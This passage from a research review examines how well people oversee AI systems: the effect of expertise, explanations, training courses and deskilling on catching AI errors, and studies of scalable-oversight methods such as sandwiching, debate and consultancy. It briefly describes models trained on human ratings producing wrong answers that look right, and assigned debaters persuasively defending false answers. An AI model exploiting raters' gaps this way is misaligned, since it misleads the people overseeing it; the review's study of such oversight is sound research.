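Sorting people by a test can produce different groups from sorting them by occupation. Only 45 of the 136 participants in the bird experiment worked mainly in biology, conservation or the environment, but 83 scored as experts. If Morrison and colleagues had used occupation instead, they would have classified at least 38 skilled birders as non-experts.

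Years of practice do not seem to reliably predict who will resist wrong advice. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate overall (p = 0.003), but neither years of experience nor any other measured trait significantly predicted which physicians would follow wrong advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a similar result among 86 intensive care doctors who chose drug doses for patients. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, simple explanations added no further influence, and neither effect was related to clinical experience. The mammography and aneurysm experiments found differences between levels of experience, but they compared broad groups of readers who may also have differed in specialised skill.

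Familiarity with AI could matter separately from subject knowledge. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people less familiar with AI tended to keep more trust in deliberately misleading explanations, but the study had too few people at the extremes of familiarity to test this reliably.

Researchers often can't check whether these differences explain conflicting results. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most studies do not report enough about participants' knowledge of the subject, AI and data analysis for accurate comparisons. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on heat maps, found only one study that examined the role of subject expertise.

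### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers ask different questions. When they compared levels of expertise on the same cases, the more expert group was usually less likely to follow wrong advice, but it often still followed a lot of it. One experiment can therefore show both that experts resist wrong advice better than novices and that experts are easily misled, as the mammography study does.

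Differences in difficulty explain more of it. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only on cases that people would otherwise get right, which is why the physicians in the dermatology experiments could seem almost immune to it. Difficulty also varies within an expert's field. In the X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful on two cases that tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs.

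The expert birders answered first and still gave up 43% to 71% of their right answers when they saw photographs with a wrong suggestion, so whether people answered first explains less than one might expect.

A more important reason is probably that some AI errors are easier to see than others. When an AI wrongly marks an aneurysm, a reader who knows what harmless variants look like can inspect the marked spot and dismiss it, but when an AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to inspect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at these cases less, which gave them less opportunity to apply their expertise.

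However, visibility alone can't explain the results, because the clue in the biased model's explanations was visible and did not clearly help. Clinicians had to recognize that clue as a sign of a faulty model, whereas the aneurysm readers only had to judge a blood vessel, which they were trained to do.

Time pressure may also matter. Gaube and colleagues told physicians that the whole study would take 10 to 15 minutes, which left less than two minutes per X-ray, and they acknowledge that people may review cases less carefully online than in a clinic. But neither they nor Jabbour, Morrison and their colleagues assigned people to different time limits, so we can't tell whether haste made experts behave more like novices.

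A study can also miss an effect because of the outcome it measures. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, wrong AI estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the residents' BI-RADS ratings, but they made decisions about patient management less accurate. Even when residents rated the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. A researcher who recorded only the ratings might have concluded that the residents' training had protected them.

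Finally, several of these studies are too small to show whether expertise protects against a wrong explanation. Having many participants is not enough if each one sees only two or three wrong AI answers, or if few of them start with a correct answer. The fall in accuracy among mammogram readers is too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain the lack of any change among very experienced aneurysm readers.

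### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would have experts and novices judge the same cases, with the same AI answers and time limit. Each person would see each wrong answer in one of three versions, chosen at random: with no explanation, with a convincing one, or with one containing a flaw that someone who knew the subject could recognise. Right answers would need the same three versions, because otherwise people who reject everything would look like good overseers. Everyone would first answer without the AI's help, and a separate set of cases would measure their skill.

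Two existing study designs show how to isolate the effects of the explanation and of knowledge. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw that dose with a faulty explanation, which the researchers made by shuffling the patient's features and their contributions to the dose. Because the AI's dose stayed the same, any further change in the clinicians' doses should come from the explanation, although the fixed order also gave them more time to reconsider.

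*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) separated knowledge from profession by giving doctors and computer science students two tasks. One was telling monarch butterflies from viceroys, which both groups were taught to do. The other was reading chest X-rays, which only the doctors had learned. If doctors resist bad explanations better on both tasks, the reason may be their general education or caution. Medical knowledge is the more likely reason if they do better only on X-rays. An even stronger test would be to teach the subject to a randomly chosen half of the novices.

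The main result would be the share of correct first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong. If experts keep a much larger share than novices even when the explanation is convincing, expertise protects them. If experts keep more than novices when they see only the AI's answer, but not when they also see its explanation, the explanation has cancelled the benefit of expertise. If experts keep more only when the explanation has a recognisable flaw, they depend on such flaws to notice the AI's mistakes.

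The cases would have to be easy enough for novices to get some right. By a rough calculation, detecting a 20-point change in the experts' lead with 80% power would take about 200 correct first answers from each group in each version, and more if each person contributes several. To give that many, novices would need about 400 attempts per version if they were right half the time, but about 2,500 if they were right 8% of the time, as the non-experts who saw photographs of birds were.

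## How far short training can raise an overseer's ability

Organisations can rarely wait ten years for reviewers to gain experience, so they would like to know how much training reviewers need to catch more of an AI's errors. The main experiments on training don't show this, because they either compare one short tutorial with none or give everyone the same course. Researchers would have to give people different amounts of training (say none, two hours, 20 hours and 200 hours) and measure at each level how well explanations help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

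Comparisons between job grades offer some evidence, because they show roughly how much years of practice help. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists scored about 26 percentage points higher than inexperienced ones on the cases where the AI was wrong. If that gain takes years of practice, a few more hours of the same practice will probably add very little. But a course can be more concentrated than practice. A radiologist may take months to come across 50 of an AI's errors and may never find out that they were errors, while a teacher can show all 50 in an afternoon.

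Job grades also leave out newcomers with 20 hours of teaching, the people an organisation would most like to know about. Even the most junior radiologist has a medical degree, and the medical students who deferred to the AI more often than physicians did had at least started one. Practice may not explain the whole difference between grades, since people who read scans badly are less likely to stay in the job.

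A course's effect also depends on what it teaches. Teaching people the task or the subject should mainly improve their accuracy when they work alone, while teaching them how AI systems fail should mainly help them decide when to keep their own answer.

### Tutorials on the task

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested how much a few minutes of teaching helps lay people tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones, written by people who had never stayed there. A simple text classifier got 86.3% of the reviews right. Some participants read a list of rules drawn from research, for example that genuine reviews say more about the room's size and layout. Others judged ten example reviews and, after each one, saw the correct answer, the classifier's answer and the ten words that had most influenced that answer. A third group got both the rules and the examples.

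In the first experiment, 480 crowd workers then judged 20 new reviews without any help from the AI. Accuracy was about 60% after every kind of tutorial. This was higher than without a tutorial, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the five versions. Examples that an algorithm had selected to cover the most important words worked no better than examples picked at random. Even so, about three quarters of those who had a tutorial called it useful, including about 90% of those who had both rules and examples.

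Interviews with 16 students suggest why the gains were small. Many of those who studied examples memorised words, such as "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review. People who make up a stay tend to name the city because they have no specific places to mention. But the highlighting didn't explain this, and all 12 students who saw examples were confused about why particular words counted. Someone who has only memorised the word can't tell when the pattern will fail, as it might in a review that compares a New York hotel with one in Chicago.

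Another of the experiments comes closest to measuring how training affects the use of explanations. Lai and colleagues randomly assigned people to a tutorial or no tutorial, then showed everyone highlighted words while they judged new reviews. The tutorial raised accuracy with all three kinds of highlighting, to about 70% with the best one. The experiment compares only two amounts of training, none and roughly ten minutes. It is also unclear whether the tutorial made people better at using the highlights or just better at the task, since everyone in this experiment had highlights and the tutorials had also helped people who worked without them.

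Even with highlights, the classifier's answer and a statement of its accuracy, trained people scored only a little above 70%. They would have reached about 86% by copying it. The trouble is that a small gain in skill does little to make a person's disagreement with an accurate AI informative. Suppose that on a yes/no question a person is right with probability u, the AI is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

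u(1 − p) / [u(1 − p) + p(1 − u)]

Suppose an AI answers two-option questions with 86% accuracy, and its errors are independent of the person's. When the two disagree, someone who is right 55% of the time has a 17% chance of being correct, and someone who is right 60% of the time has a 20% chance. This chance passes 50% only when the person is more accurate than the AI. So people who are less accurate than the AI should not reject its answer merely because they disagree, and need to know which cases they judge better than it does.

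The tutorials were badly suited to teaching that. The classifier happened to be right about all ten reviews in the example sets, so people who learned from examples never saw it make a mistake.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed a course to teach people when to rely on an AI. They assumed that learners treat a new case like the similar cases they have studied, and fall back on old habits when they remember nothing similar. Their algorithm picks teaching examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that would most reduce such a learner's errors. They proved that if learners apply each lesson only where it holds, these examples produce at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the improvement from the best possible set of the same size.

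Fifty crowd workers then trained on nine examples. They answered questions about Wikipedia passages with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After each example, the workers saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two contrasting cases and wrote down a rule for when to trust the AI. Half correctly worked out that the AI was good at certain topics and bad at others. The rest wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant.

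In the test, the workers could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. They averaged 58.2 out of 100, about the same as an untrained group's 57.6, though the untrained group had a slight advantage because they could see the AI's answers. Trained workers who had written the right rule scored 62.8 and the others 53.5, but people who can work out the rule may also be better at answering questions.

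Workers who had written the right rule also often failed to follow it, even though their rules stayed on the screen the whole time. The AI was right on seven of each person's 15 questions, so someone who handed over questions at random would have scored about 46.7% on them. These workers scored 53.4% on the questions they handed over, only slightly better.

Mozannar and colleagues plotted ability against the number of teaching examples, but only for simulated learners. In one setting, the learners initially relied on the AI too much and were 16.7 points below the best possible accuracy. After 30 examples, the gap was 6.4 points. When the algorithm choosing the examples had no information about the learners' skills and habits, and the learners applied the lessons imperfectly, the gap after 30 examples was still 15.1 points. If people resemble these learners, hours of training may matter less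 than how well the examples match each person's mistakes.

A later experiment had better results with real people. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), participants judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. An algorithm searched earlier participants' decisions for groups of similar images on which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group, such as uncongested highways at night. Trainees worked through an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, read the description and repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

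Alone, people were right 78.5% of the time and the AI 79.0%. People using the AI scored 77.2% without the lessons and 82.6% with them (p = 0.042), which was better than people or the AI did alone. Both groups had already read a card that described the AI and gave its accuracy on different kinds of image, so the lessons helped beyond what the card provided.

The researchers credit the gain to the groups of images their algorithm found, because a simpler course that gave practice and feedback on examples from another algorithm reached only 80.4% and had no significant effect. But the two courses differed by just 2.2 points (95% confidence interval roughly −1.5 to 6), so practice with feedback could account for most of the benefit.

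The same training did not help people who answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. They scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. People working alone were right 52.8% of the time, about 20 points less than the AI. Someone who learns that the AI is weak in a subject still has to answer the question, and often can't. With traffic lights, people who ignored the AI could see well enough to answer for themselves. The researchers also point out that the one-sentence explanation GPT-3.5 gave with each answer sometimes expressed uncertainty, which may have left the lessons little to add.

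Lessons about where an AI fails seem to work quickly when people can already do the task about as well as the AI. Each lesson is specific to one system, so an organisation would probably have to repeat the training when it changes the model.

### Courses in AI literacy

A more general course can teach how language models work and how to question them and judge their answers. Researchers in Lahore have run several trials with physicians who had taken such courses. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, they randomly gave half of 60 physicians access to a language model in addition to the usual reference sources. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

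Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the language model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups had taken the course, so the difference measures how much the language model helps physicians who have taken it and gives little evidence about the value of the course itself. The language model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

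*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant gain from a language model in a trial of 50 American physicians. The Lahore physicians may have gained more because of their course, but the trials also involved different physicians in different countries, and any of these differences could explain the result.

The second trial tested the effect of wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

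Physicians scored 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% when half of the recommendations contained planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. The loss on the cases with planted errors was probably about twice as large, since the other half had none.

After 20 hours of training, including practice in judging AI output critically, physicians still lost 14 points when given wrong advice. We can't tell whether the course helped, because everyone in the trial had taken it. Without it, they might have lost 25 points, or the same 14. To find out, researchers would need to compare four groups, with and without the course and with and without planted errors. By a rough calculation from the published confidence interval, about 240 physicians would give them an 80%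 chance of detecting a course that reduced the loss by seven points.

The 14-point difference is also hard to interpret. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, or over-reliance on the AI's suggestions. But the comparison group had sound advice on every case. Physicians who spotted and ignored all three planted errors would still have scored lower than that group, because they had no useful advice on those cases. In the 60-physician trial, access to the language model raised scores by 27.5 points per case. Losing that benefit on half of the cases would lower the average score by about 14 points, the entire difference.

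This match could be a coincidence, because the two trials may have used different cases and the physicians in the second scored much higher. Still, the physicians may have done no worse than they would have without AI. A group that worked without ChatGPT would have settled this.

In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make the related objection that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. No group in the trial received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so we don't know whether the physicians were especially vulnerable to an AI. The chest X-ray experiment that mixed right and wrong advice gives some reason to doubt that they were, since physicians there were about as accurate whether they believed a human or an AI had written the advice.

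In June 2026, a third Lahore trial gave warning cues to half of its 72 physicians. Because all 72 had been trained, the trial can test the effect of the cues but, again, not the effect of the training.

### Learning a subject while using an AI

Overseers often have to learn on the job while they have access to AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less that way. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs with Trio, using instructions and web search. Half could also use an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

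The programmers with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz. Those without it scored 4.15 points higher out of 27, or about 65% (Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives 67%). The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, a skill close to what overseeing AI-written code requires. Shen and Tamkin think people learned this skill by running into errors and fixing them. The median programmer encountered three errors without AI and one with it.

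Programmers scored lower on average when they had the AI, whether they had seven or more years of general experience or fewer. How they used the AI did seem to matter. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
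| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. This gives some support to the idea that explanations can teach, at least when people ask for them and have their own program to finish. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Recommending these habits with confidence would require an experiment that assigns people to them at random.

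The quiz scores also give a rough idea of how fast people can learn a narrow topic. After about half an hour, programmers without AI scored roughly two thirds on the quiz, though some of that probably came from what they already knew about similar libraries. Someone who had never written a program would need far longer. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure how much people remembered a month later. It also didn't measure whether they would catch an AI's mistakes in real code.

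Other research finds that people who rely on an AI learn less, though here too people chose how much to use it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. People made more requests when requests cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone, and worse than expected from their scores with it. An organisation that judges its reviewers by their work with an AI could therefore overestimate what they can do alone.

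*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower growth in skill, but this was not true of users on the rosters of two international contests that test people without AI. The researchers suggest that such contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it instead of practising. Or the contests may just attract people who would have improved anyway.

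*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from controlled experiments that AI help can raise performance immediately but leave later performance without AI unchanged or lower, and that the effects depend heavily on how people interact with the AI. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

### Losing skills that people already have

Even experts may lose some of a skill if they stop practising it because an AI does the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 physicians at four Polish centres. The physicians had 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres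 introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, which the physicians then used for some examinations but not others.

The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. In the three months before its introduction, physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, it matters for oversight, because someone checking this kind of system has to find the growths it misses.

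There are good reasons to doubt that physicians lost skill. The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully correct. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long physicians spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the scope, which strongly affects how much they find. Cancers and advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so physicians may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also questions whether people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

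A change of habit is more plausible over such a short time. An earlier study found that physicians' eyes travel less across the screen when an AI marks growths for them. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that physicians wait for the AI's marks and search less themselves (letters published with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Budzyń and colleagues reply that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that randomised trials should come next.

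van de Sande and colleagues argue that a shift in skills is harmless if physicians put the attention they save to good use, as long as they can still notice when the AI is wrong. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well physicians do with and without it.

But when the AI is switched off for real patients, physicians find fewer adenomas. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which physicians found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. On those figures, doing one examination in ten without AI would lower the overall rate by 0.8 points. The true drop may be smaller, because Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some physicians in the trials' comparison groups had already lost skill through using AI. Practising in simulation would avoid the drop. Van de Sande and colleagues do not say how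 much practice is enough, so a hospital would have to keep testing its physicians without the AI to find out.

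## Whether debate can stand in for knowledge of the subject

An organisation without time to teach its reviewers a subject could try to get the missing knowledge from a second AI. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Judges who could not find the flaw in a wrong answer themselves may still recognise it when the opposing AI points it out. If they can, debate replaces part of the knowledge that oversight would otherwise require.

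Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which aims to keep people's ratings of AI answers accurate and to help people decide whether to accept a particular answer. Companies train language models partly on such ratings. When a model knows more than the people rating it, they will sometimes reward a wrong answer because it looks right, and training can then produce more answers like it.

### Testing overseers who lack the knowledge

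Testing whether people can supervise an AI on questions they can't answer requires someone who knows the right answers. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test design now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the AI does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then use the method being tested to supervise the AI, without help from the experts, whose answers are used to grade the results. The closer the non-experts come to the experts' answers, the more the method has made up for their missing knowledge.

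Many researchers simplify the design by using questions with known answers instead of a group of experts, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Researchers who do this still need to measure how well the judges and the AI each do alone. Otherwise, someone who accepts everything from an accurate AI will look like a skilled overseer.

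### How debate and consultancy work

A typical debate starts with a question that has two possible answers. Researchers assign one answer to each of two copies of the same model, so one copy has to defend the wrong answer. Both write an opening argument, then read and reply to each other's arguments for a fixed number of rounds. A judge reads the whole exchange and chooses an answer. In training, the debater that persuades the judge would receive the reward. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that telling the truth would become the best way to win, because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

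Consultancy, the usual comparison, has only one AI. Researchers assign it the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The judge questions it for a few rounds and then decides. If r and w are again the shares of right and wrong answers that a judge accepts, accuracy in consultancy is

(r + 1 − w) / 2

A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, and so does one who never does.

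In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, and it sets a higher standard, because a judge who always agrees with an AI that is right 75% of the time scores 75%. Debate could therefore beat ordinary consultancy and still do worse than accepting whatever the AI says. In open debate, the AI also chooses its answer, but an opponent argues against it.

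An opponent can help or harm. Let f be the chance that it presents a real flaw in a wrong answer, g the chance that the judge recognises that flaw, and h the chance that an unsound objection makes the judge reject a right answer. A judge who would otherwise accept every answer does better with the opponent if

(1 − p) · f · g > p · h

where p is again the probability that the AI is right. In an invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time and the opponent presents a real flaw in 90% of wrong answers. A judge who recognises 80% of these flaws and falls for 10% of unsound objections scores 86.4%. Another judge, who recognises 60% and falls for 40%, scores 58.8%, far below the 80% available from agreeing every time. A more capable opponent raises f, but g and h depend largely on what the judge knows.

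### Early experiments and hidden texts

Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran the first well-known sandwiching experiment. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model, an arrangement close to open consultancy. Some questions came from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge in many subjects, and others from QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long texts. People with the model did better than either people or the model alone.

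Early experiments with human debaters and short debates did not make judges significantly more accurate, according to Kenton and colleagues. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 took their place. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate could also help when language models argued. Stronger debaters made both human and AI judges more accurate, whereas a stronger consultant made judges less accurate because they believed it more often.

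Michael, Khan and their colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. The debaters quoted passages from it, and in Khan's experiments a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. The quotations help a judge who can understand how a passage answers the question. Such a judge lacks only access to the text, which is a different problem from lacking expertise. A lay judge who sees an entire medical record may still not know which test result matters.

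Kenton and colleagues separated the two problems, though only with AI judges. They used nine sets of questions. Some relied on an article hidden from the judge, while in others, such as mathematics and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the article was hidden, judges also did better with debate than when they answered alone without the article, but no better than when they could read it. When nothing was hidden, judges that were weaker than the debaters gained little or no advantage from debate over answering alone.

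Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to argue for. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe the consultant when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so r and w were about equal. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the AI was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. This is the trade-off in the inequality above, and whether adding an opponent raises overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

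### Lay reviewers and an AI that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people without subject knowledge could improve on an AI that chose its own answers. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. In two studies, people answered two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

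In the first study, 192 participants each answered four questions alone and then again after a chat with GPT-3.5. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat, which amounts to a one-round debate.

Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the chat, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's direct answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but reading both did not significantly change how much people improved. On the questions the model had got wrong, people who read both arguments were significantly more accurate than the others. Debate is supposed to have this effect, but the comparison was unplanned and each participant answered only one such question.

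Of the 192 participants, 72 correctly answered the question that the model had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people had got the model to contradict itself, combined several of its replies to reach the answer, or both. Noticing a contradiction takes no subject knowledge, but this approach would fail with a model that gave the same wrong answer no matter how people asked.

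The second study gave people internet access and more time, but did not test debate. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list from GPT-4 of points to look up, ranked by priority.

The freelancers with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. The list may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had the AI. Ten people are too few to show that people do as well without the AI, but the results are no evidence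 that the AI's answers added much to a web search.

After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. So was a later group who earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but the questions could also be responsible. Web pages on these questions may contain the same misconception that led GPT-4 to the wrong answer, which would mislead a non-expert even without a prior belief. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to do their research before or after they see the AI's answer.

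### What people may have added in the first sandwiching experiment

These results are much less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, so Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data. On the factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was correct and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had found the model's errors by questioning it, longer conversations should have ended in correct answers more often.

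Recchia and colleagues suggest that people followed a simpler strategy. They answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. In an invented example, a person knows 30% of the answers for certain and accepts the AI's answer otherwise. If the AI is right on 75% of the questions the person knows and 75% of the rest, the person scores 82.5%, 7.5 points more than the AI, without evaluating a single argument. If the AI is right on 95% of each group, the lead falls to 1.5 points. Part of the original success may therefore have come from people knowing things the model did not, and that contribution shrinks as models learn more.

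The evidence for this strategy is indirect. People may have sent more messages about harder questions, which they were also more likely to get wrong. On the reading questions, though, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. People may have contributed a skill there that the model lacked.

### Human judges and a stronger pair of debaters

The best recent evidence for debate with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers 507 human judgements. The debaters and the consultant were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The judges saw at least as much of the evidence as the debaters did, but they lacked knowledge of the ten scientific and technological topics, which included nuclear fusion, exoplanets and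 mirror-image molecules.

Each person first chose between two general statements about a topic, for example about whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers kept the numbers of people choosing the true and false statements roughly equal. Each person then chose between two more specific statements, gave a confidence score, read a three-round debate about the statements and chose again. Some people questioned a consultant instead, and others read a debate on one question and then answered a related one.

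| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 57 before, 73 after |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 before, 68 after |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 before, 57 after |

The rise in accuracy after a debate on the same question was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 39 of the 92 judges still ended with the wrong answer. On related questions, accuracy was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, so the experiment doesn't show that judges learned anything general about the topic.

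The 16-point rise probably overstates the effect of debate. The 92 judges started well below 50%, so guessing again at random would also have raised their accuracy. Two other groups in the experiment read a debate on the same question and answered before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy across all three groups, 324 people in total, rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. This ten-point gain (95% confidence interval about 5 to 16) is harder to explain by chance than the 16-point rise.

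Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, but they report no direct test of one against the other for human judges. The two groups also differed. A larger share of the consultancy group began with the true general belief (48 of 80 people, compared with 47 of 92 in the debate group), and consultancy paid about £11 an hour on average, compared with £17 for debate. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate, but by a rough calculation the 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to +24. When all 324 debate readers are included, accuracy rose 12.7 points more with debate than with consultancy, but that interval also includes zero (−3 to +28).

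Debate and consultancy differed more clearly in how people changed their answers. Among the 324 debate readers, 35% of those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, compared with 41% in consultancy, so an opponent did not seem to make people better at correcting their mistakes. But only 16% of debate readers who started with the right answer abandoned it, compared with 44% in consultancy. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by giving people who were already right a reason to keep their answer. People in consultancy got no such reason when the consultant defended the wrong answer, which it did half the time.

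The highest accuracy came from combining judges. The researchers put people who had already read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident people. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence weighting added little, since a simple majority vote reached 62.5%, or two fewer correct groups. In a separate condition, people talked to each other, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, although they became more confident.

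Confidence was still useful for deciding which judgements to trust. After a debate, people whose confidence score was at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same sample. An organisation could send cases to a specialist when people are less confident. It should be more careful about relying on confidence after consultancy, where confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly.

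All these figures are lower than those of good models answering alone. Five commercial models, chosen by the researchers to be weaker than the debaters, answered between 85% and 93% of the same questions correctly without reading a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have done at least as well, so people who accepted its own answers would have beaten every group of human judges. Debate still has a purpose, which is to protect people from a model that may be wrong or dishonest without their knowing it. But Carro and colleagues did not test people with open consultancy, and in 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published oversight method that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern leading model.

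### AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers would like weaker AI models to judge debates between stronger ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, this rarely worked. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma chose the right answer 68% of the time when the argument for that answer came first and 27% of the time when it came second.

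These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain from debate than the human judges did. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. If so, we may learn little from tests with AI judges about how much debate helps a person who has never studied the subject.

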